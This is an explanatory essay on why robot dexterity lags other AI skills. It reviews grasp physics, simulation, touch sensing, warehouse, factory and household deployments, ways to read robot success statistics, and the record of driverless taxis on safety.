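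Handling objects would be easier for machines to learn if they needed fewer examples. In August 2026, Generalist presented a model that attempts a new task after a single demonstration, in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. According to IoT Tech News (2026), its success rates are modest and the tasks are short and simple.

### Why half a millimetre matters

A robot crossing a room can stray 10 cm from its path without harm, because it can detect the error in the next camera image and steer back. A gripper that is 10 cm off misses the glass or knocks it over, and correcting the gripper's position afterward doesn't undo a spill.

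Even a gripper in the right place has to press with the right force. Two fingers hold an object by friction if

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other, N is the force from each finger, m is the object's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 7.4. Suppose the fingertips give by a tenth of a millimetre for each newton. Each finger then has to press in less than half a millimetre further to hold the wet glass, and a camera would struggle to show either the film of water or the extra squeeze. Goldberg also says that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

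Soft objects are harder to describe than rigid ones, as well as harder to hold. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a towel takes many more because every part of it can fold separately.

These small effects are the main reason simulation has helped robots much more with walking than with handling objects. Simulated practice is fast and breaks nothing. The humanoid robot company Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times, with a program scoring each attempt, and the resulting model worked on the physical robot. Figure said this provided years of practice in a few hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it controlled real robots without further training.

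A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and its developers know the shape and weight of its body. In training, they can vary the ground's friction at random until the robot can handle the full range. This works because the robot can correct a slightly bad step with the next one. To simulate manipulation, developers need a model of every object the robot might touch, including how it bends and slips, and a way to score each task. Goldberg notes that friction depends on microscopic variations in the surface, which are extremely hard to measure. A simulation can therefore look perfect and still teach the robot a grip that fails on a real object, a mismatch roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap.

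Simulation can still help machines learn to handle objects. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* describes a system that turns a few dozen human demonstrations into nearly 3,000 simulated ones, adapted to a particular robot's arms and hands. But success in a simulator is weak evidence of success in the real world. LingBot-VLA completed 89% of attempts on 50 simulated tasks and 17% on 100 real ones. The real tasks were different and may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap.

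### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba and several factory robots, thinks most of the new data is the wrong kind. In September 2025, he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare those signals. Speech recognition, for instance, divides up sound using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep voices intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. If dexterity depends on touch, films of hands leave out much of what a robot needs to learn, however many hours a company collects.

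People depend on touch to handle objects. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip, and sensors in the muscles measure force. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled the matches and took four times as long.

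She did eventually light the match, so fingertip touch made the task faster and easier but wasn't necessary. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with her sense of touch intact, so her success doesn't show that vision alone is enough.

Robots with cameras and no reported touch sensors have also done well at some tasks. Brooks accepts that towel folding is one of them, quoting the roboticist Benjie Holson, who notes that a precision of one to three centimetres is enough and that the robot can see whether it is holding the cloth. Loading paper into a printer seems much more delicate. Xiaomi's model succeeded in seven of ten attempts after training on about ten hours of task-specific data, using only camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. Together with Generalist's phone packing, this suggests that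 vision can take robots further than Brooks's argument implies. Vision probably works best when a bad grip becomes visible before it does damage. Tightening a screw without stripping its thread is harder, because the important change is in the force and the gripper may hide the screw from the camera.

Robot hands are another limit. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Factory robots have managed without them by relying on precision. According to an article in The Robot Report, these machines need the exact position of every part, whereas imprecise human muscles can do precise work because the senses constantly correct them. Most factory arms also have stiff, heavily geared motors, so a small error in position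 can produce a large force on whatever the arm touches.

Businesses can sometimes change the object instead of the robot's hand. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, so that suction is now the easiest way for robots to pick up such packages. Warehouses can adapt their packaging in this way, but plumbers have to work with the pipes already in a customer's house. Batteries limit how long a mobile robot can work away from a charger, but they don't explain poor dexterity, since robot arms that run on mains power have it too.

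### Practice takes real time

A coding agent can run a program's tests thousands of times a day on rented computers, and a failed test costs almost nothing. For a robot, "one minute of data takes one minute of real time", as a researcher says in *Teaching robots*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A million 30-second attempts would take one robot 347 days, not counting the time needed to put everything back in place between attempts.

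Even testing a robot takes a long time. Wu, Lu and colleagues compared LingBot-VLA with three other models in 22,500 trials on 25 robots. With a limit of three minutes per trial, that could take up to 45 hours on each robot, not counting the time to reset the objects. Each failure may also break the object or the gripper. CSIRO's researchers therefore have a person take over when the robot struggles. This protects the equipment and shows the robot what it should have done, but it takes up the person's time.

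With enough money for robots, space and repairs, a fleet can overcome much of this delay because robots can practise in parallel and share what they learn. A thousand robots could make the million attempts in about eight hours. But the delay still slows research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Evolution or neglect

Moravec explained his paradox by evolution. Natural selection has shaped perception and movement for roughly a billion years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. On this account, perception and movement feel effortless because large, highly refined brain systems handle them without conscious thought. Reasoning feels hard because people are still bad at it, so a machine has less to match.

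The availability of training material predicts the order in which machines learn skills better than the evolutionary age of those skills does. The internet supplied photographs and text, and simulators supplied practice at walking. Vision and walking are far older than the skilled use of hands, yet machines can label photographs and walk, while manipulation lags. Language is recent, but computers struggled with it for decades after they had mastered arithmetic. Evolution seems to explain why people underestimate manual skill better than it explains which skills machines learn last.

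Generalist found that versions of GEN-0 with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, stopped improving as data accumulated, while versions with six or seven billion kept improving. The company sees this as support for the paradox and infers that dexterity requires far more computation than abstract reasoning. The results show that robot models can be too small, but they don't show that physical skill needs more computation than reasoning does. Seven billion parameters is few by the standards of leading language models, and Xiaomi got smaller gains from enlarging its model than from adding data.

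Less money and computing power may explain part of why robotics lagged, but probably not all of it. Once companies decided to pay for data, the largest datasets grew from tens of hours to a million hours in about three years, and robots improved as the data grew. But roboticists have worked on manipulation since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT, and factories, which have bought robot arms for about 60 years, would surely have paid well for dexterous ones.

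Low spending was probably also a result of the data gap. Most of the text used to train language models had already been written, while robotics companies have to pay for each hour of data. An industry expert cited by EconoTimes estimates that an hour of work costs about 100 yuan to film and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 876 million hours would cost 530 to 700 billion yuan, or about $75 billion to $100 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. Spending that much could close the gap in hours, but the video would not record touch.

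### What better AI would leave unsolved

Far better AI would help most by reducing the need for data. People can often copy an unfamiliar task after watching it once, so learning doesn't inherently require millions of hours of data, although adults have years of practice with other objects. Better models might also recover hand movements from old videos and build more accurate simulators. But no model can reliably predict how slippery a glass is before the robot touches it, and without force sensors in the gripper, even an excellent model has little information once the camera's view is blocked.

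Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, offers a rough way to tell hardware limits from AI limits. If an operator can do a task through the robot, the hardware is good enough and better AI could in principle take over. If the operator fails, the hardware may still be good enough, since operators face delays and poor views that a model on the robot may avoid, and GEN-1 can already work faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks. If skilled operators keep failing even with good views and little delay, the robot probably needs better hands or sensors.

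AI could help design robot fingers, but manufacturers would still have to build them and test how long they last. At one grasp every three seconds, putting a finger through ten million grasps takes 347 days, and testing more fingers in parallel doesn't shorten that time.

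## What robots do in tests and in paid work

In early 2026, Epoch AI reviewed how well autonomous robots could do 14 tasks, from inspecting underwater pipes to assembling furniture. It picked economically important tasks that use widely needed skills and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. It left out robots that repeat a fixed script or that a person steers, which excludes most robots now working in factories. For each task, Epoch assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and generalisation (how well it handles objects and places that weren't in its training), then put the task at one of five stages.

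| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown single skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
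| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied goods, working underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with only one of the eleven object-handling tasks. Epoch argues that robots succeed where their surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves to suit a robot. Nobody can rearrange the sea floor, but a submersible that drifts slightly off course can still film a pipe. Kitchens are harder for robots because they change every day and the work requires precision.

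A task's stage depends heavily on how Epoch defined the task. One robot plugged in four kinds of connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each, but Epoch's cable task requires working inside a cramped PC case, which no robot had tried. Robots had made omelettes and peanut butter sandwiches, but the cooking task includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A business that only needs one connector pushed into one socket could therefore use a robot long before any robot passes Epoch's test. Epoch also didn't choose the tasks to represent the economy, so one task in eleven doesn't mean that robots can do an eleventh of manual work.

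There was little evidence that the robots could generalise. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had practised on those particular locks. Among the household tasks, Epoch found good evidence of success in new homes only for folding laundry and tidying. Most robots in paid manual work need to generalise much less, because their jobs are close to packing similar goods at the same bench all day.

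### Stowing goods at Amazon

Epoch's main example of object handling in production is Vulcan, an Amazon robot that picks goods from crowded fabric shelves and stows new ones among them. The success rate Amazon reports for stowing is well below the 99% or more that roboticists gave Epoch for warehouse robots. For *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), observers checked 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, and the robot succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3%, it couldn't fit the item in and returned it for a later attempt. The remaining 4.8% ended in a defect, usually an item falling on the floor. The robot damaged goods in about 0.2% of attempts.

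These figures may conflict less than they seem to. Stowing is probably harder than picking, and the roboticists may not have counted attempts that achieve nothing as failures, since each wastes less than 20 seconds. But a person has to correct most defects. At its speed, Vulcan produces about 13 defects an hour, far more than a robot with 99.9% reliability would.

Most of the difficulty comes from contact with other items. The robot succeeded in 90.7% of attempts when the shelf already had a free space, but in 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside. Defects rose from 3.6% to 9.7%.

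Amazon's stowing robot is nearly as fast as a person. In March 2025, it stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. People are still quicker at rearranging items on a shelf, but Amazon divides the work among specialised machines. One opens the elastic bands across the shelf while another collects the next item, and small conveyor belts inside the gripper slide the item into place.

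The system also still needs people. One person checks incoming goods and loads them for three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, or 2.8 times what one person stows by hand. But if each defect takes two minutes to fix, another 1.3 people are needed to fix the three robots' defects. Output per person then falls to about 297 items an hour, a fifth more than by hand. The two-minute figure is an assumption, but it shows why Hudson and colleagues say wider use depends above all on reducing defects.

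Vulcan was also doing very little of Amazon's stowing. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the company expanded its trial in Spokane, Washington, from six robots to 30. People stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year. Thirty robots working 20 hours a day, every day, would stow about 49 million items, or 0.35% of that. On the 2025 numbers, Vulcan looks more like a pilot than a production system, though Amazon planned further installations in the United States and Germany for 2026, Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune. The box-unloading robot Stretch, which is fully on the market, is stronger support for Epoch's placement.

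Amazon's total of a million robots is weak evidence about manipulation because, as BTW Media points out, the machines do very different jobs. One well-established type follows a grid, lifts a set of shelves and carries it to a worker.

### Laundry and packing with remote help

Robot foundation models, which learn from broad data before developers adapt them to a job, have also begun to do paid work. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that run its π0.6 model on their own robots at customers' sites. Weave's robot folds clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* reports that the laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time and that Ultra's robot packed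 165 items an hour.

At both companies, people step in remotely when the model has difficulty. At 92% autonomy, a person is helping the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. One helper could cover at most 12 such robots, even if two never needed help at once. At 96.4%, assuming that is also a share of time, the limit would be 27. That could save a good deal of labour, but how much depends on how fast a person does the same work, which neither company reports.

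The trials are also weak evidence of how well the robots would do new jobs. Interventions at Weave halved when Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, so part of the improvement came from practice at the same work. The robots served paying customers, but the accounts come from the companies that sell the robots. A laundromat's own record of rejected clothes and labour costs would be better evidence.

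DYNA Robotics has run its robots for longer on simpler items. In a 24-hour test, a pair of its robot arms took napkins from a stack, folded each four times and put them in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that they folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%, at 60% of human speed. Epoch reports that nobody had to intervene. The arms averaged about one napkin every 102 seconds, so the 60% figure implies that a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow even with four folds. The figure may cover only the folding and leave out pauses between napkins.

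DYNA's robots also work in hotels and laundries, for up to 16 hours a day according to Heise. At Monster Laundry they folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A 1% rejection rate is probably tolerable because refolding a towel costs very little. Folding towels is also unusually uniform work. Epoch classed laundry as validated only in the lab because no robot was folding the full range of ordinary clothes commercially. Weave's robots now fold shirts, shorts and trousers of many sizes for laundromat customers, so the pilot stage seems to fit better, if it allows remote help.

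A robot can complete a task almost every time and still do it poorly. Dyna Robotics (2026) compared its original model, DYNA-1, with the newer DYNA-2. Both completed the task 99.9% of the time, but DYNA-2's results met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. Since DYNA-2's rate can't exceed 100%, DYNA-1's results met the standard at most about 65% of the time.

### A packing job at Siemens

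*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a Siemens team adapted the foundation model π0.5, the predecessor of π0.6, to one packing step at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and fit it into a cardboard box beside the main product. Nothing could stick up above the product, or the box wouldn't close.

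The team began with a copy of the workstation in a Siemens laboratory, where operators steered the arms through the task about 900 times. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents and then curl it to fit the gap, but the operators couldn't do either consistently through the robot. Shaking was also hard for the model to learn because it has no memory, so it can't keep track of a repeated movement. The team therefore had one arm lift the bag to let gravity settle the contents, then push it into the gap. The other arm tucked in any stray parts and pressed the bag flat. With this method, operators could record examples faster and with fewer errors.

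The team then had about two weeks in the factory. It fixed the box and the bin in place and added lights. At first it made the job easier by putting fewer bags in the bin, with their contents already settled at one end and none in awkward positions. After training the model on 693 recordings, the team allowed awkward positions and collected 199 more. Finally it used full piles of jumbled bags and collected 1,401. The model had to succeed in at least 70% of test attempts before the team moved on to the next round.

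Between rounds, operators recorded 242 examples of recovery from mistakes, such as a failed grasp or two bags picked up together. The factory recordings totaled about ten hours. The team also changed the software to keep the arms moving while the model calculated what to do next, and found this critical for smooth and accurate movement.

These measures got the robot through the easier rounds, but its final results "did not meet expectations". In the last tests, the robot had up to a minute for each attempt to pack a bag from a pile of 30. Zhu and colleagues give the causes of failure as percentages but no overall success rate. The percentages fit 13 failures in each of the two trials at full difficulty, which would mean that at most 57% of attempts succeeded. They also fit 26 failures, but that seems unlikely for a model that had passed 70% on easier versions.

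In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. Small parts could be hidden under the manual, or a cable's plastic clip could catch on it. In 23%, the robot took more than one bag because it couldn't tell where one transparent bag ended and the next began. Poor grasps and incomplete insertion each occurred in 15%, and some attempts had more than one fault.

Many of these failures began with a poor camera view, so more recordings from the same cameras might not have fixed them. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the second arm's camera to look from another angle, and giving the model a memory so that it could shake the bag. They also suggest letting an operator take over during a real failure. In this trial, operators staged mistakes and recorded how to recover from them, but staged mistakes may not resemble the model's own.

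Generalist's GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99% success, while ten hours weren't enough at Siemens. GEN-1 is a newer model, but the choice of task probably matters too, because a robotics company can show the tasks its model does best, while Siemens couldn't choose a task to suit the model.

### Humanoids in factories

Humanoid robots in car factories are still at an early stage. By the end of June 2026, Figure's newest model had started work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (Сергеев, 2026) reports that it sorts incoming parts and places them in carts in the order the assembly line needs them. Automated vehicles take the carts to the line. *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (eWeek, 2026) describes this as part of expanded testing at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in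 Germany. In August, people were still faster than the humanoids carmakers were using, according to *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026).

In Figure's most informative recording of similar work, an uncut hour of sorting packages, its humanoid was correct about 95% of the time but roughly four times slower than an average worker. Judging the BMW job would require knowing how many carts the robot fills in an hour and how often somebody has to help.

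The strongest claim comes from CATL, a Chinese battery manufacturer, which says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes them much harder to handle than a rigid plug. If the claim is right, robots can already do one kind of cable insertion on a production line, though that wouldn't show that they can wire an unfamiliar PC. Even 99% reliability could mean frequent stops on a fast line.

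None of these jobs clearly needs a humanoid. Epoch concludes that the human shape is rarely the best for industrial work, and Amazon's stowing robot gets close to human speed using sliding frames and conveyor belts instead of two hands. A humanoid is more attractive where an employer can't rebuild the workplace or wants one machine to move between several jobs. The BMW and CATL reports each describe a narrow set of tasks, so they don't show that a humanoid can move between jobs.

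### Unfamiliar homes and new tasks

Companies have published better tests of generalisation since Epoch's review. In September 2026, Figure reported trials in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that hadn't learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

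This is a large improvement and much stronger evidence than a video from one prepared flat, but tidying is still well short of deployment. Epoch thinks a household robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000.

DYNA tested its models at a customer's site without first training them there. DYNA-2's work met the quality standard 87% of the time, compared with 46% for the older DYNA-1. An 87% pass rate might be enough for folding napkins, since a worker can quickly redo the rest, but with DYNA-1 a worker would have had to redo more than half.

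New tasks are even harder. Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking the lid off a jar. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. With five minutes of data for each task and very little extra training, it succeeded in 83%. A business could find out in minutes whether a robot might be able to do a job, which used to take hours of recording. Reaching GEN-1's 99% success rate still takes longer, and most jobs contain many such short steps.

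### What a video can't show

A demonstration video shows that a robot did something at least once, but not how many attempts failed first or whether the robot had practised with those same objects. Some videos also obscure the robot's real speed. Epoch found that recordings of bedroom tidying often ran at up to ten times normal speed, and one company varied the speed within a video of a robot putting earphones into their case. Other videos don't reveal that a person is operating the robot. 1X's home robot Neo watered plants in a demonstration, but apparently not autonomously.

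Long, uninterrupted runs are better evidence because failures have more chances to appear. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Generalist published several such runs for GEN-1.

| Task | Attempts in a row without help | Failure rate probably below | Chance of such a run at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | 42% |
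| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.2% | Almost zero |

The third column is too optimistic if a company films several runs and publishes the best. A robot with 99% reliability would complete 200 boxes in a row about once in every seven or eight runs. Choosing the best run can't explain 1,800 blocks, so the robot must be far more than 99% reliable at that task. But a robot can finish a run without help and still do some of the work badly, as DYNA's quality figures show.

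Throughput, the number of finished items per hour, is also more informative than the speed of a single movement. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. Generalist times the robot from when it touches the box to when it finishes the last fold, so the figure leaves out the time between boxes. Ultra's figure of 165 items an hour is closer to what a warehouse manager needs to know.

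Published success rates often come from too few attempts to be precise. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 research papers on robot models. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 attempts per task, and none gave a margin of error. A robot that succeeds in 12 of 15 attempts scores 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way takes about 380 attempts.

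Small changes in a test's setup can also affect the results. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, swapping the positions of the camera and a bin changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the difference between the best models. The operator therefore didn't know which model was running, and a computer chose the order of the models at random.

Arkhangelskiy had four publicly available models move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and compared them with a person remotely operating the same robot arm and gripper. The person took 10.5 seconds per item on average. The best models took about 77 seconds, or seven times as long, counting each failure as four minutes. Because the hardware was the same, it can't explain most of that gap. The models had only standard training on 13 hours of examples, so a company that tuned one carefully for the job would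 probably do better.

This average combines speed and reliability in one number. If F(t) is the share of items that the robot has moved successfully within t seconds, and τ is the time charged for a failure, the average time is

R = ∫₀^τ (1 − F(t)) dt

Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds per item when it succeeds, and a failure counts as 240 seconds. It then averages 42 seconds per item at 90% reliability and 22.2 seconds at 99%. If a person takes 10 seconds and never fails, the robot works at 24% of human speed at 90% reliability and 45% at 99%, although its arm moves equally fast in both cases.

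How much lost time to count for each failure depends on where the robot works. In a warehouse with an attendant nearby, two minutes might be enough. A home robot that gets stuck at nine in the morning may stay stuck until its owner comes back from work, so the same failure rate means far more lost time.

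## Driverless cars as a measured case

AI has come further into everyday use in driving than in any other physical skill. Regulators require operators to report crashes and, in some places, mileage, so the public record is far better than it is for warehouse or household robots.

### From a desert race to a taxi service

In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best entry traveled a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in November 2007 six completed a course on a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other cars. Google hired engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 began the project that later became Waymo.

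In 2015, one of Google's cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said in a TED talk that year that the team wanted to make driving licences unnecessary within four and a half years, when his 11-year-old son would be old enough to get one. Elon Musk expected Tesla to reach complete autonomy in about two years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, roughly in line with the forecasts, but only in some quiet, sunny suburbs of Phoenix. The forecasts were much too early for everywhere else.

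Most of the growth is recent. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo had given 20 million rides by February 2026, 15 million of them in 2025, and that it operated in 15 US cities by October. Its fleet had reached 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The number of cities is a poor measure of the service's size, since in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco but only dozens in Denver, according to Bloomberg figures in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026).

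| Operator | Robotaxis | Cities | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,000 (October 2026) | 15 | 1.53 million rides in California in September |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September) | Target of 20 by year-end | Fare revenue up almost 400% in a year |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (October) | Over 60 (July) | Robotaxi revenue up 204% in a year |
| Baidu Apollo Go | – | 30 | 21 million miles in July to September |
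| Tesla | About 20 unsupervised (June) | Cybercab in Austin and Dallas | 1 million unsupervised miles by September |

The figures for Pony.ai and WeRide come mainly from 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), and those for Apollo Go from 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Apollo Go's distance may include driving with a safety operator on board, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's.

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and opened rides without them in January 2026. Musk had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running unsupervised the following June (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports one million unsupervised miles. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but this total may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have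 Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

### What took so long

A demonstration mostly tests a car on common events, while cars in a service also encounter events that most drivers never see. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, or about 362,000 a day. An average American driver would need almost 27 years to drive as far as the fleet drives in a day. An event that happens to a driver once in 27 years therefore happens to this fleet about once a day, and the cars have to handle it without anyone at the wheel.

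Waymo makes detailed maps of each city in advance and equips its cars with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla uses cameras and much less detailed maps, which makes each car cheaper. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, describes this as a bet that a system built mainly on learning can enter new cities faster, and points out that Wayve, which takes a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. But driving through a city is much easier than running an unsupervised service there. In June 2026, Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas and Waymo had 577.

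When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it can stop and request advice from a remote worker, who doesn't steer it. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator recorded 161,824 such stops in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, that is one about every 14 hours. If each stop took two minutes of a worker's time, an average of about two and a half people would be busy at any moment helping more than 2,000 cars. Waymo would need more people on duty to cover busy periods, and others to clean, charge and recover the cars, but remote help alone no longer takes much labour. The number of stops per mile didn't fall between the second quarter and the third.

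Cars with expensive sensors had to become cheaper too. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026) reports that parts for Pony.ai's seventh-generation system cost 70% less than before, and that each car now covers its own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Those costs exclude central research and launching in new cities, and the company still loses money overall. Insuring one of these cars costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

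Operators need permission in each place they operate, and they can lose it. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo halted its own freeway driving for more than two months in 2026. In August, California let it expand from five counties to 18, though Waymo says it will expand gradually. Growth is quicker where a service already exists. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to five service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

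### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can go a long way without one. If a car has a fatal crash every m miles on average, the chance of having none in n miles is

P = e^(−n/m)

If cars average one fatal crash every m miles, the chance that they drive 3 × m miles without one is about 5%. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 90 million miles, so an operator would need about 270 million miles without one to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no worse than average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

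Even a car with half the average rate of fatal crashes would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 270 million miles without one. Each fatal crash also raises the required distance, from 3 times the average distance between fatal crashes to 4.7 times after one and 6.3 times after two.

*Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo passed 300 million miles by late October 2026. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Whether a crash like that should count against Waymo depends on the human benchmark. Many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so an average vehicle is involved in one about every 60 million miles, whoever is at fault. On that benchmark, 300 million miles would be enough to show that Waymo's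 rate is lower after one fatal crash, but not after two.

Adding up the miles also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo keeps changing its software and entering new cities, so miles driven in Phoenix in 2022 are weaker evidence about a car in Denver in 2026.

In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the same arithmetic, that record shows only that such incidents probably happen less than once every 127,000 miles. Waymo's cars in California had a collision about once every 166,000 miles, counting even the slightest touch. Tesla's mileage was therefore too small to show that its notable incidents are rarer than Waymo's collisions of any kind.

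### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Researchers can compare safety over fewer miles by counting less serious crashes, which happen more often. Waymo calculated in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions.

The best peer-reviewed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to police, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% rarer,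 although that figure rests on very few events.

People often don't report minor crashes, whereas federal rules require driverless operators to report theirs. In their 7.1-million-mile study, Kusano and colleagues adjusted the human figures for this and for differences in vehicles and roads. A larger correction for unreported crashes raises the estimated human crash rate, so the exact percentages in the comparison depend partly on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

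Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. In a study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

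A driverless car also has fewer people in it to injure, but that can't explain the whole 80% reduction in injury crashes. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger. Even if every injury crash involving a human driver hurt only people in that driver's car, leaving the car empty half the time would reduce injury crashes by only about half. Property damage doesn't depend on the number of passengers, and those claims fell by nearly as much as the injury claims.

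These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in the cities where they operate. That average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo considers outperforming drivers at their worst too easy a test and looks for a benchmark closer to a normally careful driver. The published crash reductions don't show how its cars compare with such a driver. There is also still too little data on deaths to draw conclusions.

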